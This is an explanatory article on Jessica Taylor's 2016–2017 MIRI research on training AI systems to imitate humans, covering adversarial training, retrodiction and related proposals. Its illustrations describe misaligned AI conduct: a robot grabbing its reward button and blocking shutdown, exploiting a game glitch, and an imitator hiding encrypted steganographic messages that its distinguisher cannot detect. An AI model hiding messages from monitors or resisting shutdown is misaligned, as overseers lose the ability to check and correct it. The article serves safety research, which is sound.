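# Jessica Taylor on training AI systems to imitate humans, 2016–2017

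## What a human-imitator is and why imitation looked safe

In AI safety research, a human-imitator is a machine-learning system trained to answer questions as one particular person would. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a series of short technical pieces on such systems in 2016 and 2017. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe. Taylor and others hoped that a good enough copy of a sensible person would be about as useful and harmless as that person.

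Taylor posed the problem in *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on Arbital. A human can answer any question in a given set with a string of text. The designers have a collection of questions paired with the human's answers, and they must use it to train a model to answer new questions much as the human would. Nobody has to define a good answer, because the human's answers take the place of a definition.

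Imitation is harder with text than with labels. A system that labels photographs picks from a short list, and its designers can check whether it picked the same label as the human. But two people can answer a question equally well without sharing a sentence, and the same person would word the answer differently on another day. So the model has to learn a range of likely answers, and its designers need a measure of similarity that doesn't require an exact match. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016), noted that a human-imitator will try to copy every aspect of the human's behaviour, which would include habits of spelling and tone as well as the substance.

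In 2015, MIRI announced in *Grants and fundraisers* that Taylor would become a research fellow at the end of that summer. In May 2016, Taylor introduced a new MIRI research programme for the case in which techniques like those of current machine learning lead to general AI (MIRI, 2016). The third of its eight problems was finding safe training procedures for human-imitators. Taylor credited many of the initial ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and to Paul Christiano, a computer scientist with his own proposals for controlling AI systems. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) expected the programme to take up about half of its research effort, with Taylor leading it.

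The pieces appeared on two websites, Arbital and the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Arbital was a site of linked explanatory pages that also hosted Christiano's essays on AI control. MIRI opened the forum to the public in March 2015 for technical discussion of its own research problems and similar ones (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). The AI Alignment Forum superseded it in 2018, according to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*. Taylor's Arbital pages are working notes, each about a page long, for readers who already knew why anyone would want to imitate a human.

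### The argument for safety

The reason is short enough to write out in full.

1. The human would not do the catastrophic thing.
2. The imitator does what the human would do.
3. So the imitator does not do the catastrophic thing.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt one of them. The premise about the human is modest. It requires only a person who would not answer the questions the operators plan to ask with a plan to kill them. Christiano made this point in an Arbital essay about what he called act-based agents, systems that follow their users' short-term preferences about what to do next. He wrote that one needs only the vaguest understanding of humans to guess that killing the user is not something the user would do. The operators also choose which human to copy. The argument therefore depends mostly on the other premise, that the imitator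 does what the human would do.

Imitation was attractive compared with the alternative, a system that searches for whatever scores highest on a written goal. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's paper setting out the new programme, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) judged that writing a fully correct general-purpose goal by hand appears impossibly difficult. A strong search finds the places where the written goal differs from the intended one. Their simplest example is a system rewarded for its score in a video game that has a glitch yielding very high scores. A system too weak to find the glitch would play properly, but a stronger one that finds it will exploit it and ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about.

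Taylor gave a more everyday example in a 2016 talk, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A robot stands in a room full of ingredients, and its reward is a human's rating of how close it comes to making a sandwich. If the robot is capable enough, it gets more reward by taking the reward button from the human and pressing it itself. Suppose the designers get the robot to pursue the sandwich itself instead of the button. Simply making one might succeed 99.9% of the time, with the remaining risk that somebody switches the robot off. A plan that also prevents people from switching it off might succeed 99.9999% of the time, so a search for the plan most likely to succeed selects that one.

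An imitator in the same room would be trained to behave as the human does. If the human would make a sandwich, the imitator should make one too, and seizing the button would be a bad imitation. Greater capability can take a system that searches for a high score further from what its designers intended, but it should bring an imitator closer to the human, with an exact match as the limit.

Taylor and colleagues saw one reason this contrast is slightly too simple. They considered giving an AI system the goal of doing whatever a trusted human would have done after some time to reflect. They argued that this goal, if optimized correctly, leads to an outcome no worse than if the trusted human had had the system's capabilities. But a system that pursues it as a goal in the world might operate on the human's brain to find out what the human would have done. The safety argument concerns a system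 that produces the human's answer, so it doesn't cover one that searches for whatever steps would help it find that answer.

Imitation also limits what an AI system can do. Christiano wrote that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, and that in some sense this is why they are robust. When MIRI presented its *New paper* (2016), it described a scale from full autonomy to imitation, where operators give up some of the benefits of advanced AI in exchange for milder failures. Taylor was slightly more hopeful in her talk, suggesting that an imitator might use a machine's cognitive advantages while mostly keeping to fairly normal strategies.

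In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that much of machine learning already relied on imitation, though researchers seldom described it that way: object recognition systems copied human labellers, translation systems copied translators, and transcription systems copied transcribers. The main exception was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. Christiano did not expect imitation to become dangerous as it scaled up, but thought it might stop working, so that engineers would replace it or add to it. Large language models have since followed roughly that course. Their developers first train them to predict human-written text, which amounts to imitating many people at once, and then add reinforcement learning.

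### Christiano's copycat

Christiano was sympathetic to imitation but also wrote a pointed criticism of it on Arbital, *Against mimicry*. He called the system a "copycat" because it works out what its user would do in a given situation and does the same. He thought the idea was more sensible than it first appears, but concluded that it was seriously flawed.

The user is never literally in the AI's situation, so Christiano defined "what the user would do in the AI's situation" by supposing that the user operates the AI by remote control, acting in their own interest and sending outputs in the same format as the AI's. The copycat predicts what the user would send. The user will have information that the AI lacks, but Christiano thought the prediction problem handles this naturally, because the AI predicts the user's behaviour from the sensor readings it does have. That may not fully solve the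 problem. If the user steers left or right depending on something only they can see, the best available prediction gives some probability to each direction, and a copycat that chooses at random according to those probabilities will sometimes steer in a direction the user would never have chosen.

Another worry is that humans are bad at many of the jobs they want machines to do. Robotic controllers already performed tasks that a person would find very difficult when controlling the same robot by hand. Christiano suspected that the AI could imitate a human who has AI help. One system handles the basic motions, the human uses it to demonstrate a complex task, and another system learns from the demonstration. Much of his later work grew out of this idea.

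Predicting how a person would solve a problem may also seem roundabout compared with solving it directly. Christiano replied that a predictor can use ordinary AI techniques as tools. For example, running a planning algorithm helps predict which plan a person will follow. This is a fair answer on efficiency, but it puts a planner inside the imitator, which gives rise to some of the later worries about imitation.

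The copycat's advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Christiano valued this because it is easy to understand and rules out most catastrophes at once. For example, the copycat will not plot to take over the world unless its user would.

His serious objection is that the guarantee assumes the machine can match the human, and he expected that most realistic systems could not do so exactly in any rich domain. His example was a robot learning to stack blocks. The human demonstrator succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can knock the pile over just as the human does, but it takes ten seconds to stack the blocks. How can it best imitate the human?

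On several natural definitions, the best imitation is to fail every time. One definition uses the chance that robot and human do the same thing in a given trial. That chance is 5% for a robot that always fails and zero for one that always stacks slowly, because the human never takes ten seconds. Another uses the difficulty of telling the two apart. An observer who sees one trial, equally likely to be the human's or the robot's, can always tell whose it was if the robot stacks slowly, but will guess right at best 97.5% of the time if the robot always fails.

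Christiano also mentioned the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the robot does each thing *b* with probability *q*(*b*) and the human with probability *p*(*b*), one form of the measure is the sum of *q*(*b*) log(*q*(*b*)/*p*(*b*)) over everything the robot might do. Any chance of a slow stack makes the sum infinite, since the human's probability of a slow stack is zero. Failing every time gives log 20, or about 3. (With the human and the robot swapped, the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because it can never produce a three-second stack, so that version gives no guidance at all.)

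The designers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the human never does. The same calculation applies to written answers. Suppose a mathematician solves 95% of a set of problems in half a page each and writes "I don't know" for the rest, and no one can predict which problems will get which response. Suppose a model can also solve the problems, but only by long case-checking that the mathematician would never write. If the model is trained to match the mathematician, it will write "I don't know" for every problem, which is useless but harmless. If the other 5% of the mathematician's answers were careless errors instead, the result would be worse, because the model would reproduce only the errors.

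Christiano concluded that designers can still train an algorithm to imitate a person, but they have no guarantee that it will do only what the person would do, and they should not even want one. Its behavior depends on how it approximates an objective it cannot meet. MIRI also doubted that strict human imitation was feasible, writing that it "probably isn't efficiently implementable". The objection is weaker where a machine can do nearly everything the human can, but in 2016 no machine could do that for open-ended written answers.

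Christiano thought the obvious response was to go back to maximization. A system could infer the human's goal from their behaviour and pursue it, or it could maximize a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He called this sensible and the only response anyone really understood at the time. But it also brings back the search for a high score that imitation was meant to avoid, so he still thought it was worth spending some time trying to fix direct imitation. His "Mimicry and meeting halfway" was one attempt.

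### How to train it, and how close is close enough

The claim that the imitator does what the human would do raises the practical question of how to train a system so that the claim is true or nearly true. Taylor compared two training methods. One rewards the imitator for fooling a second system that tries to tell its answers from the human's. The other rewards it for the probability it can show it gave to the human's actual answer.

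The other question is whether an approximate imitation is safe enough. Suppose the human would give a catastrophic answer to any one question with probability *p*, and the trained imitator is at most ε more likely than the human to give any kind of answer. Then the imitator gives a catastrophic answer with probability at most *p* + ε, and the chance of at least one over *n* questions is at most *n*(*p* + ε). If *p* is zero and ε is one in a thousand, this bound reaches 1 after a thousand questions and no longer guarantees anything. But the bound describes the worst case, and the imitator's errors might all be harmless, such as misplaced commas.

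Yudkowsky objected, as Christiano reported in a comment beneath the essay on act-based agents, that a system that predicts humans might learn the generalization that humans take whatever action maximizes expected utility, get the utilities slightly wrong, and kill its users because that action ranked highest. Christiano was "not impressed". He wrote that any human would find this a comically bad prediction of a human, so the question is how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. Ryan Carey, who worked with Taylor on the MIRI programme, replied that the optimism seemed right for actions within the range of things humans do, but that a system that optimizes could still find extreme actions with catastrophic results. The disagreement continued in 2025, when *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) answered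 six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could drive humanity extinct.

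## Two ways to train a human-imitator, and a proposed procedure

Generative adversarial training, which Taylor's Arbital page takes up first, uses two learning systems. The imitator writes answers. The distinguisher reads a question and an answer and judges whether the human or the imitator wrote it. One round of training goes like this:

1. The designers pick a question that the human has already answered.
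2. The imitator writes its own answer.
3. The distinguisher receives one of the two answers, unlabelled, and estimates the probability that the human wrote it.
4. The distinguisher scores for judging correctly, and the imitator scores if the distinguisher takes its answer for the human's.
5. The training algorithm adjusts both systems to raise their scores.

A simple example shows why this should lead to imitation. Suppose the human answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, while the imitator answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. If the human gives answer *x* with probability *h*(*x*) and the imitator with probability *m*(*x*), the best estimate of the probability that the human wrote *x* is *h*(*x*)/(*h*(*x*) + *m*(*x*)). This is 44% for A and 75% for B, so a distinguisher that attributes every A to the machine and every B to the human will be right 60%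 of the time. The imitator can reduce this to 50%, or chance, only by also answering A 70% of the time.

Taylor used Sudoku to show that the method lets designers recognize a bad imitation from the distinguisher's success rate. In the example, the human always solves the puzzles but the imitator can't. The distinguisher catches the imitator every time without having to solve the puzzles itself, because it can check a completed grid for repeated digits. Another advantage Taylor listed is that if some efficient program could imitate the human, the imitator can get a good score by doing what that program does, although training still has to find such a program.

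The method has trouble with differences that are harder to check. In Taylor's other example, the human always produces photos of cat drawings, and the imitator produces photos of cat drawings with messages hidden in them, a technique called steganography. If the distinguisher can't detect the messages, the imitator isn't penalized for including them. The distinguisher also has the harder task, because it has to look for every way of altering the pictures, while the imitator needs only one. The method can therefore show only that the distinguisher can't tell the imitator's behaviour from the human's, which isn't enough for the safety argument.

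The score doesn't reward hidden messages, so something else in training has to encourage them. This later happened with CycleGAN, a set of image networks. Researchers trained it to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the maps back into photographs, with a distinguisher checking that the maps looked like maps. The system hid details of each photograph in its map as a faint signal, which helped it rebuild the photograph. LessWrong's *GAN* topic page lists a 2022 case study by Jan Czechowski that treats this as an alignment failure.

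### Retrodiction

Retrodiction trains the imitator without a distinguisher. Given a question, the imitator assigns a probability to each possible answer. The designers then look up the human's answer and score the imitator by the logarithm of the probability it gave that answer. A probability of 1 scores 0, and lower probabilities get increasingly negative scores. Taylor chose the name because the imitator must be able to show, in hindsight, that the human's answer was likely.

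If the human answers A 70% of the time, as before, an imitator that forecasts 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B has an expected score of 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3, or about −0.61 with natural logarithms. Forecasting 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the expected score to about −0.76. No forecast has a higher expected score than the true probabilities, which makes the scoring rule proper. The difference of 0.15 between the two scores is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the average taken over the human's probabilities. This version is always infinite for Christiano's block-stacking robot, but a system that writes text can keep it finite by giving every string some probability.

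An imitator that hides messages in its pictures gets a lower score here, even if nobody could find the messages by looking. It has moved probability onto pictures with messages and away from pictures like the human's, which have none.

But this requires computing the probability of a given answer, and many programs that produce answers have no easy way to do so. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) calls such programs implicit models. They use a random procedure to generate data directly, as simulators do in weather science and ecology. A weather simulator can generate a plausible day of weather, but computing the probability of that exact day would require adding up the probabilities of all the runs that produce it.

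### Taylor's proposed procedure

Taylor's forum post from early 2016, *A possible training procedure for human imitators*, starts from the steganography problem and replaces the two opposed systems with one. This system is given the beginning of a string the human wrote and is trained to predict the next bit under a proper scoring rule. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each bit gives a probability for the whole string. To produce a new answer, the designers sample from the predictions one bit at a time. If the predictions are very good, the answers will closely follow the human's distribution.

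Taylor noted that predicting a string bit by bit might take much more computation than producing a string that passes for the human's. The post therefore adds hidden data *a*, which the system predicts bit by bit with a distribution *p*, and a function *f* that turns *a* into the answer.

Taylor's example is a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building sentences with a probability attached to each rule. The hidden data is the tree of rules that built the sentence, and *f* maps the tree to its words. Predicting the tree is easy because each step is a choice among a few rules, but predicting the next word directly is harder because several trees may fit the words so far. For example, "She hit the man with the umbrella" has two trees, one for each person who might be holding the umbrella, and the sentence's probability is the sum of the two trees' probabilities.

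In general the probability of an answer *x* is the sum of *p*(*a*) over every *a* for which *f*(*a*) = *x*. There may be far too many to add up, so Taylor proposed importance sampling. After seeing the human's answer, the system uses another distribution, *q*, to propose hidden data that would have produced it. For each proposal it computes *p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*), and the average of these ratios estimates the probability of the answer. Dividing by *q*(*a*) corrects for the fact that *q* proposes some values more often than others. All this happens only in training. To answer a new question, the system samples hidden data from *p* and applies *f*. (The post mentions one other way to estimate the probability, which is to count the possible hidden values approximately with hash functions.)

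Suppose a human picks two primes below 100 at random, possibly the same one twice, and writes down only their product, in this case 8633. There are 25 such primes, which make 625 equally likely ordered pairs. An imitator can copy this human perfectly by drawing two primes the same way and multiplying them. Its answers would have exactly the human's distribution, so no imitator could do better under adversarial training.

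Under retrodiction, it must show that 8633 was likely, which requires the factors, 89 and 97. The human could have picked them in either order, so the probability of 8633 is 2/625, or 0.0032. If *q* proposes each order half the time, every proposal gives the correct value, (1/625)/(1/2) = 2/625. If *q* only ever proposes 89 first, the estimate is 1/625, half the true value.

If the system can't factor, it has to guess among the 625 pairs, and a wrong guess counts as zero. If it makes a hundred guesses, there is about a 73% chance that all of them miss. The estimate is then zero and the score is minus infinity, even though the imitator does exactly what the human does. A crude imitator that spreads its probability evenly over the whole numbers from 4 to 9,409, the smallest and largest possible products, scores about −9.15 every time, so training would favor it. Yet only 325 of those 9,406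 numbers are products of two primes below 100, so about 96.5% of its answers would be ones the human could never give.

According to Taylor's Arbital page, the main disadvantage of retrodiction is that a machine that can efficiently imitate a human isn't guaranteed to be able to efficiently build a model that provably gives the human's answers high probability. For example, an imitator can quickly multiply two primes hundreds of digits long, but nobody has published a fast way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Adversarial training has a different weakness with such numbers, because a distinguisher that can't factor them might also accept an imitator that multiplies three large primes instead of two.

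A commenter on the forum post asked whether there are distributions that a system trained this way can't imitate correctly, even though imitating them is within its power. The products of large primes look like such a case. The same commenter thought the proposal looked much like a variational autoencoder, then one of the leading methods for generating data, in which one neural network produces data from hidden variables and another guesses the hidden variables from the data. The two differ in where the logarithm goes. A variational autoencoder averages the logarithms of the ratios, and Taylor's version takes the logarithm of their average. Writing E for the average over proposals from *q*, and counting only proposals that produce *x*, the relation is

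E[log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*))] ≤ log E[*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)] ≤ log *P*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the true probability of the answer under the model. Suppose *q* finds both orders of the factors but proposes 89 first nine times in ten. The average ratio is still 0.0032, with a logarithm of −5.74, while the average of the logarithms is −6.11. Taylor replied that the choice probably makes little difference. What matters for training is that both quantities stay at or below the truth, so the imitator can't expect to gain from a poor *q*.

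Retrodiction scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. A flawless imitator of the prime-picker averages about −5.77 because the human's choice is unpredictable, while a flawless imitator of the Sudoku solver scores 0 because a proper puzzle has only one solution. Designers who see −5.77 on an unfamiliar kind of question can't tell whether the imitator is flawless or very poor. For Sudoku, a distinguisher that checks the grid would show whether the imitator solves the puzzles.

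Taylor thought the procedure seemed easier than predicting a human's string directly, but that it might still be harder than the adversarial method.

### Letting the distinguisher ask for help

The commenter had also agreed that steganography "looks kind of bad for adversarial methods in the limit". A natural remedy is to let the distinguisher inspect the imitator's internal state. But then the distinguisher only has to check whether the record of the imitator's computation ends in the answer in front of it, so the imitator can never win. Taylor returned to this problem in *Generative adversarial models informed by arguments*, posted on 27 June 2016. The distinguisher should be able to learn what sort of computation the imitator runs without learning which random choices it made this time.

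Taylor's solution adds two more systems, an adviser and a misinformer. (The post calls the imitator the actor and the distinguisher the critic.)

| System | What it sees | What it produces | When it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | The question | An answer | When the distinguisher takes its answer for the human's |
| Distinguisher | The question, the answer, and messages from the adviser and misinformer | A guess about who wrote the answer | When the guess is right |
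| Adviser | Who wrote the answer, and the imitator's internal state | Messages to the distinguisher | When the distinguisher guesses right |
| Misinformer | Who wrote the answer, and the imitator's internal state | Messages to the distinguisher | When the distinguisher guesses wrong |

The distinguisher isn't told which of its two informants is the adviser. Suppose the imitator plagiarizes where the human would not. The adviser can find the copying in the imitator's internal state and send a report that points to the copied passages. The distinguisher can check the report, so the misinformer can't mislead it with a false one. The imitator loses the round, and over time training should remove the plagiarism. The same arrangement could expose hidden messages, provided the adviser can find them and show them in a form the distinguisher can check.

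The design still makes the distinguisher's job too easy in some cases. When the imitator wrote the answer, the adviser can give the distinguisher a full record of the computation. To stop the distinguisher from telling the imitator's answers from the human's, the misinformer must invent a plausible record of the imitator producing the human's answer. It can do this only if the imitator's computation is "reversible", meaning that one can work back from an answer to random choices that might have led to it.

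In the primes example, the misinformer faces the factoring problem again. When the imitator writes 8633, the adviser reports that it drew 89 and 97, but when the human writes 8633, the misinformer has to find those factors from the product alone. If the numbers are too large to factor, the missing record reveals which output is the human's, and even an imitator that copies the human perfectly loses. Taylor noticed that the proposal resembled retrodiction and wasn't sure it differed substantially from variational autoencoders, which also allow only reversible computations, though perhaps in a different sense.

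So the extra systems may help less than they first appear to, but they can bring evidence about the imitator's internal workings into the game. A later method called debate has a similar structure. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* presents a version in which two language models that know more than the judge argue for opposite answers. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the model arguing for A gets a small reward and its opponent gets a small penalty. Both models can present evidence, much as Taylor's adviser presents its report. But the judge in a debate decides which answer is correct, so debate doesn't train a system to imitate anyone.

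### What language models changed

In 2017, Li, Monroe and colleagues applied adversarial training to conversation in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. They trained a system to write replies that a distinguisher could not tell from human ones, and compared the distinguisher to the human judge in a Turing test. But adversarial training had its great successes with images. The 2022 paper *Are GANs overkill for NLP* suggests one reason: the probability of a sentence may be easier to estimate than that of an image, because a sentence is made of discrete symbols and an image of many continuous values.

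Large language models learn from text in nearly the way Taylor's post first suggests, before it introduces hidden data, but they predict tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of bits. The technique is older than the post, and its success did not depend on the post. If a model gives the three tokens of a human's answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the whole answer has probability 0.09 and a log score of −2.41. One pass of the model over the text gives all the probabilities needed to compute the score exactly, so the designers need neither a *q* nor a distinguisher. This resolves Taylor's worry about computing the score. As long as training consists only of prediction, the model also gains nothing by hiding messages.

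An exact score doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though. To write the product of two large primes directly, digit by digit, a language model has to compute which endings would complete such a product. It could easily produce one by writing down the primes first, but the human's answers in the training data contain only the products. Taylor's concern that prediction can be harder than production therefore still applies. It is less clear how often this matters for ordinary questions, since people rarely answer with numbers chosen to be hard to factor.

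A model can also score well despite failures that a reader would notice. Suppose a model puts 0.1% of its probability on nonsense at every token and is otherwise perfect. This lowers its log score by only 0.001 per token. But in a thousand-token answer, it has a 63% chance of writing some nonsense, and a distinguisher that read whole answers would soon learn to detect it. Developers reduce the problem by excluding very unlikely tokens when they generate text. They also test models on tasks with checkable answers, which provides the absolute standard that Taylor found missing from retrodiction.

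Hidden data also appears in many current models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning corresponds to *a*, and deleting it corresponds to *f*. The probability of the answer alone is a sum over all the reasoning that might have led to it, and a single pass does not compute that sum. A related difficulty arises when a programmer requires a model's output to obey a rule, such as being valid code. Blocking forbidden tokens one at a time can lead the model into dead ends and distort the distribution over whole strings. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) shows how to estimate, with little computation, importance weights that can help correct the distortion.

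The reinforcement learning that follows the prediction stage often uses scores from a second model trained to judge answers. Much like Taylor's distinguisher, this second model can't penalize a flaw it doesn't detect.

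## Partial imitation and the 2016 MIRI agenda

Adversarial training and retrodiction both reward an imitator for matching the human in every respect, including irrelevant details such as spelling habits. For a hard job, this might defeat the purpose, because modelling an engineer's mind could take more work than learning engineering. Taylor and Christiano each looked for a way to require less of the imitator, Taylor by changing what the score rewards and Christiano by changing what the human does.

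### Scoring some aspects more than others

In March 2016 Taylor, writing as jessicat, sketched several ways to build a selective similarity metric, a score that gives more weight to matching the human in chosen respects. The simplest is moment matching. The human answers a question with a number, and a predictor outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian (a bell curve). Training rewards the predictor for curves that give the human's actual answers high probability. To imitate the human, the system draws a number from the curve.

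Suppose the human answers 10 half the time and 20 half the time. For a curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the expected log score is

−log(*s*√(2π)) − (25 + (15 − *m*)²)/(2*s*²),

because the average squared distance between *m* and the human's answer is 25 + (15 − *m*)². The score is highest at *m* = 15 and *s* = 5, the mean and standard deviation of the human's own answers. But the most likely number under this curve is 15, which the human never gives. If the system rounds to whole numbers, only about 10% of its answers are 10 or 20. Another 63% fall between the two, and the rest lie below 10 or above 20.

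That may not matter if the number is a rough budget. Suppose instead that the number is a boat's distance in metres from the left bank as the boat passes under a bridge, with a pier at 15 metres between two arches. The human always steers through one arch or the other. The imitator matches the human's average position and spread, but steers at the pier more often than at any other spot.

In the general version, the designers choose some features of behaviour, the predictor estimates their averages (the moments), and the system samples from a distribution with those averages. Taylor suggested exponential families, in which the probability of a behaviour is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The designers could keep the boat from hitting the pier by adding a feature worth 1 when it clears the pier and 0 when it hits. The human's average is exactly 1, so an imitator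 that matches it never hits the pier. But this works only if the designers think to include the pier. Much of the appeal of imitation was that nobody had to write down what matters, and a selective metric loses some of that advantage.

Taylor's less trivial example uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. The predictor outputs a reward function, such as a weighted sum of features of the situation. The system models the human as a noisy reward-seeker, who usually but not always picks the options with high reward. The predictor scores well if this model assigns a high probability to the human's actual sequence of actions. To imitate the human, the system runs this model on the predicted reward.

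Suppose a courier takes a 3-kilometre route three times as often as a 4-kilometre one. A model whose only feature is distance can reproduce this exactly by making a route a third as likely for each extra kilometre. If a 2-kilometre path through somebody's garden is then added, the three routes have odds of 9 to 3 to 1, from shortest to longest, so the model cuts through the garden 69% of the time. The courier would never do that, but the training data doesn't show it.

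Taylor called it "unclear" how safe selective imitation is, since the system may act dangerously wherever it isn't doing a task the way a human would. The hope was that the flaws in a bad model of the human would not cause edge instantiation, Arbital's name for an optimizer's tendency to satisfy a goal through some extreme case. Taylor wanted someone to check whether imitation by inverse reinforcement learning could behave dangerously in a realistic case. The two examples suggest that this method deserves more suspicion than the bell curve, which fills in the unmatched parts of the behaviour with noise. A reward-seeker fills them in with whatever scores best, so giving it more options can take it further from the human.

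Taylor's other idea was to add scoring rules together. The sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper, because the true probabilities give the best expected score under each rule and therefore the best expected sum. (Taylor noted that convex functions characterize proper scoring rules, and a sum of convex functions is convex.) Suppose the human reaches one of two conclusions 90% of the time and, independently, uses British spelling 90% of the time. One model has learned the spelling habit but gives the two conclusions even odds. Another has learned how often the human reaches each conclusion but gives the two spellings even odds. Under the ordinary log score, each model loses an average of 0.37 compared with a perfect forecast. If the designers add a second log score for the conclusion alone, the first model loses 0.74 and the second still loses 0.37.

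A perfect imitator would still beat both, so this kind of selectivity only affects which mistakes an imperfect imitator makes. It looks like the safest of Taylor's suggestions, but it saves the least work, because the imitator still scores higher for getting the spelling right.

### Meeting the imitator halfway

Taylor's page pointed to a proposal by Christiano, *Mimicry and meeting halfway* on Arbital, as another way to make imitation more efficient. It leaves the standard of imitation alone and asks the human to do the task in a way that is easy to copy. The set-up extends adversarial training. (Christiano names the human Hugh, the imitator Arthur and the distinguisher, or evaluator, Eva.)

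1. The human does the task. The human has to succeed and, within that limit, tries to make the distinguisher take the result for the imitator's.
2. The imitator makes its own attempt. Nobody tells it what counts as success, and it scores only by passing for the human.
3. The distinguisher looks at both results and guesses whose they are.
4. All three adjust and play again, until one of them is stuck.

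This answers Christiano's own objection about the block-stacking robot, whose best imitation of a fast human is to fail every time. A human playing this game can slow down. If the human takes ten seconds and never drops a block, the robot's best imitation is to stack the blocks slowly and successfully too. Similarly, in the boat example, if either arch will do, the human can take the left one every time, and a narrow bell curve around 10 imitates that choice well.

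Christiano claimed that the method can teach whatever lies in the "intersection" of the human and the imitator, meaning whatever both can do in ways the distinguisher can't tell apart. The argument assumes that the distinguisher can learn to recognize success. If the imitator still fails when training ends, the distinguisher can tell it apart from the human, who always succeeds. The distinguisher must then have divided the ways of doing the task into human-looking ones, which the imitator can't learn, and machine-looking ones, which the human can't learn. Training should work if no such division exists.

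The intersection can be much weaker than either player. In Christiano's example, the human can move only by walking and the machine only by crawling, so the intersection can't move at all. Christiano proposed building up from there with a further bootstrapping scheme, but he was less sure how often it would work than he was about similar schemes for other systems.

The argument for safety is that no player is rewarded for effects in the world. The imitator is rewarded for passing as the human and the distinguisher for telling them apart, so only the human is trying to accomplish a task. A distinguisher that recognizes a catastrophe would treat it as evidence that the imitator acted, because the human is unlikely to cause one. This gives the imitator an incentive to avoid catastrophes, but as in any adversarial training, the protection fails for those the distinguisher doesn't recognize.

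The human's part is also demanding, because looking like the machine requires understanding how the distinguisher tells them apart. The distinguisher must therefore be transparent, explain its judgements or give detailed feedback, and the human may need AI assistants as well. To save labour, Christiano proposes playing the game only occasionally once the system is in use. The imitator chooses an action, and most of the time the system takes it. Occasionally the system first pauses while a human who has not seen the action works out an alternative that is both desirable and likely to pass for the machine's, and the distinguisher guesses which is which. The imitator can't predict when this will happen, so it chooses every action as if it will.

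### Robust human imitation

By July 2016, MIRI had renamed its imitation problem "robust human imitation" in the full agenda. The agenda introduces it through the related problem of ambiguity identification, in which a system stops to consult its operators when its training examples don't settle what to do. In section 2.2, Taylor and colleagues extended this idea by making the human's advice the whole objective, so that the system would "do what a trusted human would have done" given time to think. They wanted a measurable score that always improves as the imitation does. Christiano's robot example shows that defining such a score is not trivial.

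The formal version reuses Taylor's question-and-answer task, in which a system A learns from a large corpus of one human's earlier answers, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*xₙ*, *yₙ*), and then answers new questions. The agenda also requires some statistical guarantee that A will eventually and robustly give good answers.

The agenda's introduction sets a strict standard for guarantees, such as "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. The precedent for this is "knows what it knows" learning, in which a system answers only if all the hypotheses that still fit its data agree, and otherwise asks the human. Efficient methods of this kind existed only for sets of hypotheses far simpler than free text would require. The formal version also treats good answers and the human's answers as the same, though they differ whenever the human is wrong.

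One candidate was adversarial training. If the distinguisher, B, understands grammar but not content, A learns to write grammatical answers instead of correct ones. A more intelligent B would help with that, but not with the problem in the agenda's next section. There A hides messages in cat pictures, as in Taylor's earlier example, but encrypts them with the public key of a third system, C, which alone has the private key needed to read them. The messages sit in the lowest-order bits of the image, which would otherwise be random, so they look like noise to B even if B is more intelligent than A. In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor asked how much smarter than the imitator a distinguisher has to be. In this case, it would have to be smart enough to break the encryption.

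The other candidate was the variational autoencoder, which Taylor and colleagues thought particularly promising. But it can efficiently imitate a human only by using reversible algorithms. They called this "a fairly strict limitation" and asked whether extra information could make other tasks reversible. Sometimes it can. For instance, the factoring problem disappears if the person who multiplies two primes also writes them down.

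They also doubted that imitation would scale to the work of an engineer designing a new type of jet engine or a topologist answering mathematical questions. To imitate such a person, a system might need to learn a detailed psychological model of them, which could be much harder than learning to do the engineering directly.

Later evidence on copying individuals gives the doubt some support. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), agents built from interviews predicted people's survey answers 83% to 86% as well as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, but basic demographic facts alone were enough for 74%. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined only how far each person's answers departed from the average. Across four datasets, language models explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of that variation, and predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate.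 Fine-tuning one model on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model then captured less of what set individuals apart. Models do better with style, and in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers trained in creative writing preferred the style of models trained on one author's works to that of expert human imitators. So models seem to be best at copying the habits of wording that Taylor thought it inefficient to copy. However, the survey models had less data than the large corpus of one person's answers that the agenda assumed.

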